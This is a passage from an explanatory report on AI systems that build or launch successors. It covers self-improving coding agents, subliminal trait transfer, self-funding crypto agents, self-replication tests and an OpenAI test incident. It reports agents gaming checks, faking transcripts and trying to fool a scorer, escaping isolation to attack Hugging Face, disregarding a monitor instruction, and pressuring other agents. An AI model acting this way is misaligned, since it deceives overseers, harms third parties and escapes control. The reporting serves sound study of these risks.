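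There are good reasons to treat the number as uncertain. The benchmarks cover tasks with answers that are easy to check, where models do best, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. METR gave little weight to a staff poll on Slack, in which some people estimated that the latest model let them work up to twelve times as fast. Readers also can't retrace METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give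 other developers a roadmap.

The disagreement has practical consequences because Anthropic has set itself an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

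Even a confirmed doubling wouldn't show that models had begun to commission their successors. Staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

Training a large model takes enormous amounts of computing, but a harness is just software, and coding agents can write software. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe a system in which coding agents produce new coding agents by editing their own code. The underlying language model stays fixed, so every improvement has to come from the harness. One round goes as follows:

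1. The program picks a parent from an archive of agents.
2. A language model reads the logs of the parent's attempts at a benchmark and proposes a change, which the parent makes to a copy of its own code.
3. The altered copy, the child, attempts tasks from the benchmark.
4. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score.

The program doesn't always pick the best agent, because a mediocre one may lead to something better. It gives each agent a weight, w, which grows with its score and shrinks with the number of its working children:

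w = s / (1 + n), where s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5)))

Here a is the share of benchmark tasks the agent solved, and n is its number of children. An agent that solved 50% of the tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solved 30% and has no children gets 0.12, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to become the next parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test that uses real bug reports, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had added tools for viewing and editing parts of files, for example, and had begun to try several solutions and choose among them. Newer models have since saturated SWE-bench, so these scores are dated, but two comparisons remain useful. Progress was weaker when the researchers kept the agent doing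 the editing fixed, so the improved agents were apparently also better at improving agents. Progress was weaker still when the researchers discarded the archive and built only on the latest version, so keeping the lower-scoring agents helped.

Von Neumann expected random changes to the builder's own parts to leave its offspring sterile. The Darwin Gödel Machine faces this problem, so it keeps a child out of its archive if the child can no longer edit code. Its changes are not random, however, and selection favours whatever raises the score. The researchers added a check for agents that falsely claimed to have run tests. One agent got a perfect result by removing the markers the check relied on, without fixing the false claims.

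An agent's benchmark score may also be a poor guide to how well its descendants will perform. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) found that agents with high scores can have disappointing descendants. Their *Huxley-Gödel Machine* therefore judges an agent by the performance of its whole line of descendants, and it found better agents than earlier methods while using less computing time.

In both systems, the AI writes much of the specification and builds the new agent. People supplied the benchmark, paid for the computing and wrote the loop that determines when the next agent is built. This is closer to commissioning than anything in the laboratories' index because each parent agent builds a new one, but the parent can't be said to have decided that there should be one.

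### How a builder's traits reach what it builds

A person can read the code that an agent in such an archive passes on, but training data can pass on traits that a reader would not find. In the best-known demonstration, *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered the output to leave only plain number sequences, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on about 10,000 examples. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

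Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student in this way. The researchers trained a teacher model on insecure code, which is known to make some models give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions, while the original model gave none. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or worked through math problems.

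The result has an important condition: teacher and student must start from the same base model, or from one with very similar weights. Numbers from one family of models generally left another family unaffected. The researchers also proved a limited mathematical result that helps explain this. Suppose that teacher and student begin with identical weights, and that training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount, d. On any input x, the teacher's output then shifts by about J(x)d, where J(x) records how strongly each output responds to each weight. When the student takes one small step towards imitating those outputs, its own weights move by an amount u, proportional to the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x)d. Comparing the two directions gives

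u · d ∝ average of |J(x)d|² ≥ 0

A squared quantity can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. If the models start with different weights, each has a different J and the argument fails. The proof covers a single small step, while real training takes many steps on sampled text. It therefore makes the experiments less surprising but doesn't guarantee the same outcome elsewhere.

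Later work suggests that the effect is more fragile than it first seemed, but also harder to rule out. Zur and colleagues (2025), in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed that a model's output layer ties certain words to certain numbers, so that making "owl" more likely also makes particular numbers more likely. Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found that transfer doesn't need such ties. They traced it largely to a few points in the text where teachers with different preferences would have written different things, and found that rewording the prompts usually stopped it. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), by Draganov and colleagues, however, describes a modified version, designed as an attack, that works on ordinary text, crosses between different models and survives paraphrasing. This shows what someone could do deliberately, but is weaker evidence of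 what happens by accident.

Because the effect depends on a shared base, a successor that begins from newly initialised weights should be largely safe from it. But companies often train several versions from one base, and the older version's data could then pass its quirks to the newer one. A model can also pass on traits that are visible in its data. If a laboratory trains a new model on another model's flattering answers, the new model will probably learn to flatter, whatever its base, though filters might catch those answers. Anthropic warns that such problems could compound under recursive self-improvement, with today's rare misalignment becoming more frequent and less understood as models build their successors.

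### What it would take to remove the human order

At AL5, the top of Epoch's scale, a system would identify a problem, determine what work it needed, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement. That solution could be a database repair, so reaching AL5 would not require commissioning a new model. To commission its successor, a model would have to decide that a new model should exist and specify what it should be like. It would also need computing power it could use for the training run without asking permission, and the ability to start the run, judge the result and place the new weights in a harness to make an agent.

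Most of these abilities exist in part. Laboratories would mainly have to change what they permit agents to do. A company might, for example, give an agent a monthly computing budget and tell it to keep improving the company's models. If the agent then decided to start a training run, no person would have ordered the new model, although people would have authorised the spending that made it possible.

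OpenAI's published goal is to have an automated AI researcher working "under human supervision" by March 2028.

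## Programs that pay for and launch their own offspring

A laboratory that gives an agent a computing budget can stop paying at any time. Some developers have tried to remove that dependence by writing programs that hold their own money, rent their own servers and pay for new agents with whatever is left over. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses its title as the term for an AI system that can keep itself running this way without ongoing human help. Software meant to do this has existed since at least late 2024, but there is very little evidence that any such program covers its costs from its own earnings.

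### How an Automaton pays for itself

CryptoRank reports that on February 17, 2026, the developer Sigil Wen announced that he had built the first AI that earns its existence and replicates without a human. The program is called Automaton, and anyone can download its code. Conway Research's *Automaton*, the documentation that comes with the code, explains how the program works.

A person starts the first Automaton and gives it a name, its creator's address and a "genesis prompt" containing its first instructions. The program then generates a wallet on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Anyone who holds the wallet's cryptographic key can spend the money in it, which suits a program because a bank would ask which person or company owns the account. The new wallet is empty, so someone has to fund it.

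The Automaton spends its money on Conway Cloud, a service that rents out servers and sells access to language models. It pays in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep the value of an ordinary currency such as the dollar, and no person has to open an account. The models come from other companies and have included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. An Automaton is a harness that pays for its model as it goes, so it doesn't need to hold any weights.

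On each turn, the model receives its instructions, history and current balance, then chooses what to do next. A separate timed program, the heartbeat, checks the balance between turns. When money runs low, the Automaton switches to a cheaper model and drops nonessential tasks. When money is nearly gone, it does as little as possible except look for income, and it stops if the balance reaches zero.

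An Automaton with money to spare can launch a child in four steps:

1. It starts a new sandbox, an isolated server environment.
2. It transfers money to the child's wallet.
3. It writes the child's genesis prompt.
4. It starts the child and leaves it to run.

Here the parent program is the commissioner, and the software that sets up the server and starts the child program is the builder. The parent specifies only the genesis prompt. Wen's code and the company that trained the model determine nearly everything else.

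An Automaton's child has its own wallet and keeps running for as long as it can pay, unlike a sub-agent in a coding job, which ends once it returns its result. If the parent runs out of money first, the child becomes an orphaned agent. That would be a fault in a coding tool, but here it is by design. The code records the lineage, and parent and child can send each other messages.

Besides separate wallets, Qu and colleagues describe two other arrangements. In one, all the copies share a wallet, so the developer can stop them by withdrawing the funds. In the other, a mixed arrangement, each copy keeps a private wallet but pays the developer part of its surplus. They expect these two to appear sooner because the developer profits from them. Conway can profit another way, by renting Conway Cloud servers to Automatons.

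Every child also inherits a short "constitution" that forbids harm and deception and requires the Automaton to accept its own end rather than break the rule against harm. An Automaton can rewrite much of its own code while running, but it can't edit this file, and its creator can inspect every change it makes. The model may still disregard the constitution, as OpenAI's Astra agent disregarded the instruction about its monitor.

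### What any Automaton has earned

The documentation describes how an Automaton could earn money but gives no figures for what any of them has earned. It presents honest paid work as the only path to survival, but it also lists a command that lets the creator add funds, with 5.00 as the example amount. An Automaton that is still running after a month may therefore have found customers, or its creator may have added funds.

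*Thursday links*, in the newsletter The Breakdown, gave the balance of Wen's own AI as 42.17 USDC, or about $42. The balance doesn't show where the money came from. Anyone can list the payments into a wallet because Ethereum is public, but a payment from a customer looks much like one from the owner's other wallet. *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, an article in the cryptocurrency publication Bankless, described Conway Cloud's ability to deliver at any meaningful scale as "yet to be verified".

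In *Surviving as an AI Agent*, a post on a programmers' website, the account Tiphis writes as an autonomous agent called Fortune Cat. Tiphis claims to have run on Conway Cloud for more than 230 hours and launched 371 worker agents, about one every 37 minutes, all of which have stopped. Nobody appears to have verified this, and a person could have written the post. It lists several ways to earn money, including tips for articles, but doesn't include an amount earned. It gives the agent's remaining balance as about $7.61 and ends with a request for tips.

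Even if the post is accurate, these workers were more like a coding tool's sub-agents than independent offspring. Tiphis describes them as short-lived, with tasks lasting at most four hours, and says they often failed because of network faults, timeouts and lack of funds. The post doesn't mention any worker earning money or launching an agent of its own.

Evidence from other agents is also limited. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. They also cite the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, on which one of the best agents of its time completed only 2.5% of the work to standard. Newer models may do much better. But the index doesn't measure profit, and an agent can lose money on a job it completes if the model costs more to run than the client pays. Qu and colleagues consider self-supporting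 agents a near-term possibility but concede that there is little evidence of any agent supporting itself over long periods in realistic conditions.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objects to the aim itself. Bankless quotes him criticizing agents that "lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI". His objection applies whether or not today's Automatons make money, though a profitable one would worry him more because its owner would have less reason to check on it.

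### Spore.fun and the price of a child

An earlier experiment, Spore.fun, did produce several generations of agents. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which rents out secured computing, opened it to the public on December 25, 2024. Each agent issues its own cryptocurrency token and promotes it on X. The agent's program runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't look into.

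*A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes the rules of *Spore.fun*, which let an agent have two children once its token reaches a fully diluted valuation of $500,000. This valuation is the token's current price multiplied by the number of tokens that could ever exist. A billion tokens at a twentieth of a cent each would reach the threshold, but the agent couldn't spend $500,000, because selling even a modest share of the tokens might push the price down. Holders of the parent's token vote on proposals about what its children should be like and what they should do.

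Once a token passes the threshold, the program copies the parent's settings with some random changes, creates a wallet for the child and issues a new token. If the token doesn't pass the threshold within a set time, such as 14 days, the agent shuts itself down. Phala advertises that the agents evolve "without human intervention".

*Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes a four-month study of the agents, which involved collecting 17,214 posts by the original agent, tracing its descendants' tokens on the blockchain and interviewing two of the developers. The original agent had two children, Adam and Eve. The next three generations numbered six, four and one. By May 18, 2025, only the original was still alive, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

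If each parent was allowed two children, Adam and Eve should have had at most four between them. Hu and Rong report six without explaining the difference. The developers may have changed the rule, or it may not have covered some launches.

People shaped the experiment at almost every stage:

- Traders set the token prices, so they determined which agents could breed. Attention on social media moved those prices more than anything in the agents' settings.
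- Developers rewrote the launch procedure twice after fast-moving traders, some of them bots, bought up new tokens the moment they appeared. Hu and Rong call these changes crucial to the survival of later generations.
- Developers also had a kill switch that could end any agent.
- X limited how often the agents could post and could suspend their accounts.

Adam and Eve had some influence over their descendants, though a person decided to act on their responses. When a developer proposed adding community-chosen features to the agents' offspring, Adam posted that it wanted none of them, while Eve welcomed the idea. The two agents had started from identical code. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to what each had stored in memory and to the randomness of the language model, and they don't treat it as evidence of intent. Tong then turned the two answers into different rules for each agent's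 descendants.

The decision to launch a child was even simpler. The code launched one when a number that trading changed passed a threshold. This is commissioning in the same minimal sense as the program that starts another support agent when fifty customers are waiting.

Spore.fun also provides little evidence about whether agents can support themselves by working, because its money came largely from speculators. The same is true of Terminal of Truths, an AI-run account on X that Hu and Rong describe as a model for such projects. It got $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen by asking for it.

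### When a line of agents grows

How quickly a line of agents grows depends on its reproduction number, R, the average number of successors per agent. If R stays the same and the founder is generation 0, the average size of generation n is

Rⁿ

With R at 1.6, the fifth generation has about ten members on average. With R at 0.8, it averages about a third of a member, so most such lines have ended by then. A line with R at or below 1 eventually dies out, unless every agent leaves exactly one successor, as in von Neumann's two-copy design. Even when R is exactly 1, the size of each generation varies by chance, and eventually one generation leaves no successors.

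In Spore.fun, the number of children per agent was 2 in the first generation, then 3, then 0.67, then 0.25. The last agent had none. Averaging over the whole line would hide this rise and fall. Every agent except the founder has a parent in the line, so a line of N agents that has died out averages (N − 1)/N children per agent. Unless the line is very small, that is just below 1, however many generations it lasted.

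For an agent that pays its own way, R depends on money. Suppose it earns y dollars a week, costs c dollars a week to run, and has T weeks of earning before it stops. If launching a child costs L dollars and the agent spends its entire surplus on children, then

R = T(y − c) / L

The figures that Qu and colleagues collected make it possible to try this out. The blogging agent made about $200 in a week. They also mention a model, MiniMax M2.5, that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, or $168 a week. These figures come from different systems and leave out other costs, so the example is only an illustration. It also needs two assumptions: that launching a child costs $400, including starting money that the child uses up before it begins to earn, and that each agent earns for 20 weeks. The weekly surplus is $32, and

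R = 20 × 32 / 400 = 1.6

Changing one figure at a time by 10% shows which assumption matters most.

| Change | Weekly surplus | R |
|---|---|---|
| None | $32.00 | 1.60 |
| Income 10% lower | $12.00 | 0.60 |
| Running cost 10% higher | $15.20 | 0.76 |
| Launch cost 10% higher | $32.00 | 1.45 |
| Earning life 10% shorter | $32.00 | 1.44 |

Income matters most, closely followed by running cost, because the surplus is a small difference between two much larger amounts. A 6% fall in income, to $188 a week, would bring R down to 1. If the price of running the model halved, R would rise to 5.8, so a line that is failing at today's prices could start growing soon after a price cut.

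The example also assumes that a child earns as much as its parent. Agents that run the same kind of blog compete for the same readers. If those readers are worth $2,000 a week in total, that income is enough for about ten agents at $188 each, and the line stops growing there however cheap it is to launch another. It could grow further only if its members found new kinds of work.

Even a line with a high R can end early through bad luck. Suppose that 60% of agents fail before launching anything and the other 40% launch four children each. R is again 1.6, but the chance that the whole line eventually dies out, q, satisfies

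q = 0.6 + 0.4q⁴

The smallest solution is about 0.69, so roughly seven in ten such lines die out. If someone started a hundred, about thirty would probably survive.

According to Qu and colleagues, a line of agents persists if it launches new instances faster than others take them down. This is equivalent to R being above 1 if agents stop only when they are taken down. Agents also stop when they run out of money, so a real line would have to launch them faster than this condition implies.

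### A simulated fleet of servers

A recent simulation shows that early growth can be misleading. In *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) designed EternalSeedBox, a fleet of file-sharing servers that follow fixed rules and don't use a language model to make decisions. They ran the real code in accelerated time against replicas of the Bitcoin network and a server-rental marketplace.

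Renting one node costs €98 for 30 days. Every twelve hours, each node checks its funds and extends its lease if it has less than 30 days left. It may launch a child if doing so would leave it enough money to keep running, which for a typical node means 90 days' rent. The child gets 30 days' rent and 40% of the parent's remaining money. A node about to lose its server sends its remaining money to the richest node it can find.

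In one run, the founder received €10,000, enough for about 3,060 days of rent, and the fleet had no other income. By the researchers' formula, the founder's first child would start with enough for about 1,230 days, leaving the founder with about 1,830. The fleet grew from one node to 33 within 25 days, but the nodes were only dividing the original €10,000. An observer who saw only those 25 days could not have distinguished the fleet from a thriving population. No more births followed, and the last node expired on day 153.

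In the second run, the nodes received an income. The fleet recorded 268 births and 190 deaths over 510 days, and usually had 40 to 80 live nodes. Most nodes were short-lived, and a few rich ones launched many of the replacements. But Dogariu and Pouwelse set the income at ten times what the fleet needed to survive, because about half of the simulated payments never arrived. They also made total income grow with the number of nodes, which rules out the crowding that would limit a group of blogging agents. The population levelled off only because they paused the income whenever the population reached 60 nodes, close to the most their computer could handle.

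The run therefore shows that the launch mechanism works when money is plentiful, but not that customers would provide the money. Storage on the fleet would cost €241 per terabyte per month, about ten times the commercial rate, so the nodes would need customers who couldn't get what they wanted elsewhere.

Dogariu and Pouwelse describe the fleet as running without a human operator once the first node has started. In the prototype, though, every node checks a shared code repository once a minute and installs any new version. Anyone who controls the repository can change how the whole fleet behaves almost at once. They list this as a risk and plan to put changes to a vote instead, which would still leave people in charge of the code.

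### Can a model copy itself unaided?

An Automaton depends on companies that sell access to their models, and those companies can cut it off. An agent that could copy its own weights from one machine to another would not have this weakness. Researchers test for this ability mainly because of rogue replication, a threat model covered in a later section, in which agents spread beyond anyone's control.

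Pan and colleagues ran the best-known early trials. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (March 2025), they tested 32 AI systems, each a language model in a harness with ordinary computer tools. They told each system to replicate itself and counted a trial as a success if a separate, working copy was running at the end without human help. Eleven of the 32 succeeded, including one whose model had only 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. In the group's first study, from December 2024, a Llama model from Meta had succeeded in 50% of trials and a Qwen model from Alibaba in 90%.

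These results caused some alarm at the time, but the task was fairly easy. Each model had access to its own weights and only had to copy some files, start a program and fix whatever went wrong, which is routine work for coding agents in 2026. It didn't have to earn or spend any money.

*SOCK* (Raizada and Chavarria, September 2025) sets a higher standard. The benchmark tests whether a copy keeps running and whether the model can reproduce in different computing environments, and it grades replication and persistence on separate scales. Both open and proprietary models ran into significant obstacles, including trouble retaining context and making decisions that involved several agents. Comparing the two types is complicated because a proprietary model normally has no access to its own weights, so it can only start a new harness that calls the same service, much as an Automaton does.

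The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the necessary skills separately. Its *RepliBench* benchmark (April 2025) covers obtaining resources, obtaining a model's weights, installing a model on new computers and keeping it running there. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. On the hardest versions, this fell to nine of the 20. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AISI reported that the best models' success rate on its replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%. It added that the tests use simplified, controlled environments and that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

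Success rates on separate skills also overstate the chance of completing the whole sequence. An agent with an independent 60% chance of success at each of four steps would complete all four about 13% of the time. An agent that can retry failed steps would do better, and one that loses its money or account after a single mistake would do worse. All of these models are well behind those of late 2026, so their failures are weak evidence about what current models can do.

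In May 2026, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported that some AI agents could set up working copies on other computers without human help, although some models installed a different model's weights instead of their own. An agent that installs another model's weights may have created a different agent rather than a copy of itself.

An agent that carried its own weights would no longer depend on a company to sell it answers, but it would have to rent processors powerful enough to run the model. If those cost $2 an hour, or $336 a week, the blogging agent would lose $136 every week and never save enough to launch a child.

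## A large group of agents that organised itself

The agents in the largest known case of self-organisation weren't limited by what they could earn, because a laboratory was paying for them. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents gave one another orders, but people had launched the original group, so it isn't obvious that any agent commissioned another.

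### How the group formed

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness. The agent must use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

On the evening of July 8, an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed other agents using the same internal software service, so it left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

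These numbers come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. Both are AI safety organisations. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the records and found that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

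Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check the transcript of each run and reject any flag not obtained by the intended method. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

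Wijk and colleagues think the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. They had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for answers. The two motives are hard to separate, because another agent's transcript might reveal both the answers and how the scorer worked. Either way, the agents were trying to pass the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things".

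### Who gave the orders, and who obeyed

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger computing budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes, and the new agent became the group's main organiser. It sent hundreds of assignments, roughly 10% of all those on the message board while it was active. Agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that began with this organiser.

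Most of its assignments served one of three projects: replacing the impossible targets with easier ones, tampering with the transcripts, and interfering with the scorer. Other agents maintained shared tools. When the attack on Hugging Face began, new coordinators emerged and assigned agents to different parts of it.

Some experiments could end the run of the agent that tried them. The organiser appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to take the risk. One agent, KAM1196A, agreed to an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that its own score was already lost and that the result could save "hundreds". KAM1196A's reasoning suggests that it gave in, though the investigators did not confirm that it ran the experiment.

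The agents obeyed each other only some of the time. One agent asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and another said no because this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to gain access. The first agent complied, even though it had proposed sending the email from a computer the group had broken into. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead. Agents also ignored requests to hold off making changes.

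Nobody controlled who could post under which name. On July 13, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 posted the keys needed to check their signatures, and they sent 429 signed messages. The signatures could show that the same agent had written two messages, but not that it was authorised to give orders.

Direct orders explain only part of the attack. Of the 100 agents whose motives the investigators classified, 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour. Many agents joined after reading that others had made progress. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% quickly took part. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent recognised the activity as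 malicious and stayed out. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that tried.

### Did any agent launch another?

OpenAI's researchers launched the test runs, and neither report describes an agent launching another agent or rules it out. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, including large joint projects and team structures, but not for agents launching agents. They would probably have noticed launches on a large scale anyway, but could easily have missed a few.

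OpenAI's models can launch a small number of sub-agents when the harness gives them a collaboration tool. OpenAI explains that in this incident, agents working on independent tasks communicated through an improvised channel instead. This suggests that they did not have the tool, though OpenAI doesn't say so outright.

The agents started other software. Some left scripts that would send information about the scorer to the message board after the agents had stopped. On Hugging Face's servers, one agent installed a program that collected commands every five seconds, ran them and returned the results. The program did no planning, so it was a remotely controlled tool and not an agent. On July 20, OpenAI shut down six "pods", units of running software, that its models had created on the company's own computers. OpenAI does not mention a language model running in any of them.

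If any agent had started another and given it a task, that would have been commissioning, no matter who had launched the first agent. On the available evidence, all 1,200 agents would have existed without the message board, because OpenAI's researchers had ordered the runs. The organiser changed what agents worked on, but no one has shown that it started any new ones. This was therefore coordination, with a great deal of delegation between agents that were already running.

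The group grew from one member to about 1,200 in five days by recruiting, and its known reproduction number was zero. Many of the recruits came from new batches of agents that OpenAI launched on July 10 and 11.

The group's dependence on OpenAI became clear early on July 12, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them. By then or soon afterwards, all eleven of the attack's most important coordinators had stopped. A remaining agent took over some of the coordination the next day, but activity had already fallen sharply. If the coordinators had been able to launch agents, they could have replaced those that stopped or left copies running elsewhere. OpenAI would then have had to find those agents as well as stop its own test.

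Later agents used what the group left behind, although the group did not launch anything itself. After July 13, agents rediscovered the message board and adopted its system for signing messages. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to the software service.

The main model may also have learned to communicate this way during training, when an earlier, unintended message board was available. OpenAI reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant overall, but the more serious kind had risen sharply. New agents could therefore inherit the habit through the model's weights, although people had ordered the training.

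### What the records could show

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI identified its own models as responsible five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face had by then reconstructed more than 17,000 events, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports, but could not tell from them which model was involved. OpenAI's internal records allowed a much fuller account.

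| Record | What it revealed | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's record of more than 17,000 events | The steps of the attack | Which model was behind it |
| About 1.2 million entries from the main message board | The text of more than 70,000 messages and files | Messages that agents exchanged elsewhere |
| About 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning | Which agents wrote and read the messages, and what reasons they gave | Missing stretches, and faked results in about 7% of transcripts |

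To check how complete the transcripts were, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages and looked for the agents that had written them. They found the exact action that produced 93 of the messages and a likely author for six more. They estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board. The faked results they found were small tests by agents learning to alter their own transcripts, but they might have missed more skilful fakes.

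The investigators nearly published a much weaker account. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later worked out that these held only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back for a third visit and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. They learned only then that agents had successfully faked results.

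OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It chose the period, June 26 to July 13, which left out the earlier incidents in training and the later break-in to its systems. It could remove non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators could not run the main model themselves. METR had called for broader investigations that would also cover causes in training and whether agents would do worse things in other circumstances. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. OpenAI has published its own analysis of the training, but Wijk and colleagues did not check it.

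Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, so people could read only a small part of them. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often managed large nested trees of sub-agents. The clearest example of commissioning in the episode therefore occurred during the investigation.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. This affects the figure of 700 attackers, which depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement of what each agent was doing, more than the figure of 1,200 agents, which rests largely on a simple text search.

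### Prompt management or a society?

In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport first described the swarm as a way of managing prompts. A program that keeps calling a language model builds up a longer and longer prompt, so it hands one step to a second program with a fresh, shorter prompt. This describes coding agents and their sub-agents well, but not this incident.

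After readers objected, Newport added a correction on September 1, accepting that OpenAI had run many hundreds of independent programs, each of which did little or nothing to direct secondary ones. He was therefore describing coordination rather than the commissioning in his first account.

Newport was responding to more dramatic accounts, including a summary from the Dwarkesh Podcast that described "three consecutive secret AI civilizations". The idea of a succession has some basis, because agents in training had been leaving each other notes since May, and OpenAI erased an earlier message board on July 6. The July group also had a division of labour, rules for objecting to plans, and members willing to take risks for the others. But OpenAI's term, "automated agent collective", fits the evidence better than "civilization", which suggests a continuity and independence that the group lacked.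 The group relied on OpenAI for all its known members, and its main period of activity lasted only days. It also never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period the investigators studied.

Newport also warns against taking the agents' written reasoning at face value, because models can invent plausible explanations and repeat themes from science fiction. This is a good reason to be careful about motives, but it doesn't cast much doubt on the coordination, because the assignments, replies and refusals were on the message board and investigators could trace most messages to the agents that wrote them. The agents' actions also support part of the account of their motives. They already had the flags but kept looking for ways to make them appear legitimate, which makes sense if they expected something to check the transcripts.

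Newport's readers also disagreed about how surprising the cooperation was. OpenAI had trained the main model to work with other agents, and believes the habit spread from the official collaboration tool to improvised channels. One reader replied that it was still not obvious that hundreds of agents with different tasks and no manager could work together effectively. Training may explain why the agents were willing to help better than it explains how well they organised themselves. A researcher at OpenAI suggested to Wijk and colleagues that training might also explain why agents took orders from others that had no authority over them, but testing this was outside the scope of their investigation.

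## Factories where robots help to build robots

A software agent can start another in seconds if someone pays for the computing, but a new robot needs metal, motors, chips and hours of assembly and testing. The number of robots can therefore grow only as fast as factories can get parts and assemble them. On September 12, 2026, the Chinese company UBTech opened a factory in the southern city of Liuzhou under the slogan "robots building robots". The slogan is partly true, because UBTech's robots mostly carry parts to the people and machines that assemble the new robots.

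### What the robots do in Liuzhou

The plant covers about 14,000 square metres and makes two families of industrial robot, the two-legged Walker S and the wheeled Cruzr. UBTech plans to make more than 10,000 robots a year, or one every ten minutes. These are the company's own figures, repeated in two state media reports, Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026) and Global Times' *‘Robots building robots’*.

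*每10分钟下线1台 机器人造机器人！优必选超级智慧工厂年规划产能超万台* (张 and 刘, 2026), a report for Shenzhen's news website, describes the work in more detail. Cruzr robots take boxes off pallets, stack boxes, and load and carry materials. Their cameras let them cope when a box has shifted or a stack is arranged differently. Driverless carts and forklifts connect the parts of the plant.

Final assembly relies on other machines. Each unfinished robot sits on a table that rotates 360 degrees so that workers and robot arms can reach every side. Workers move heavy parts with power-assist manipulators, lifting arms that take the weight while a person steers. A robot contains more than 2,000 screws in over 50 sizes, and dedicated stations control how tightly each one is fastened. To finish one robot every ten minutes, the plant has to drive more than three screws a second, which requires many specialised tools working at once.

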